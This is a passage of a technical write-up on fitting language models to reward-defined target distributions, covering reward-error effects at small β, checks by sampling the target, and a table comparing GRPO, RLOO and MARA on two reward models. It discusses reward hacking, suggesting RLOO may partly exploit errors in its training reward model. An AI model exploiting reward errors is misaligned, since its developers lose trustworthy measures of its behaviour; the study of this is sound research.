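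Graded rewards have the same problem, and a small β makes it worse. An error of 0.1 in the reward distorts the odds as much as a real difference of 0.1 would change them, by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.01 but only 2.7 at β = 0.1. Under the sentiment target of Go and colleagues, a text that scores 0.9 when it should score 0.5 gets 357 times the weight it should.

To check whether the reward is at fault, the developer can collect samples from the target itself, by rejection sampling or by reweighting reference texts, and have people judge them. If these samples are poor, fitting the target more closely will make the policy worse. If they are good but the policy's texts are not, the problem is that the policy fits the target poorly.

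A policy can also acquire a target's strengths. In the experiment with film reviews, the extra training had removed much of GPT-2's ability to summarize news articles. After f-DPG matched the policy to the original model on texts of up to 40 tokens, the policy regained much of that ability, although this training used no news articles or summaries.

Neither Go and colleagues nor Kruszewski and colleagues trained on a deliberately flawed reward and scored the result with a trusted one. Such an experiment would show whether some divergences exploit reward errors more than others when the fit is imperfect. GX-Chen and colleagues made a related comparison with MARA, which isn't a version of f-DPG. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with one reward model and evaluated it with another on different prompts:

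| Method | Training reward | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 |

RLOO had the highest training reward but the smallest gain on the second reward model, and that gain is within the margin of error. MARA with the forward penalty had a slightly lower training reward and a clearly higher score on the second model. RLOO may have partly learned to exploit the first reward model, but the change of prompts could also have contributed to this pattern. The second reward model is also learned and may share some of the first one's errors, so its score is a weaker check than human judgment.
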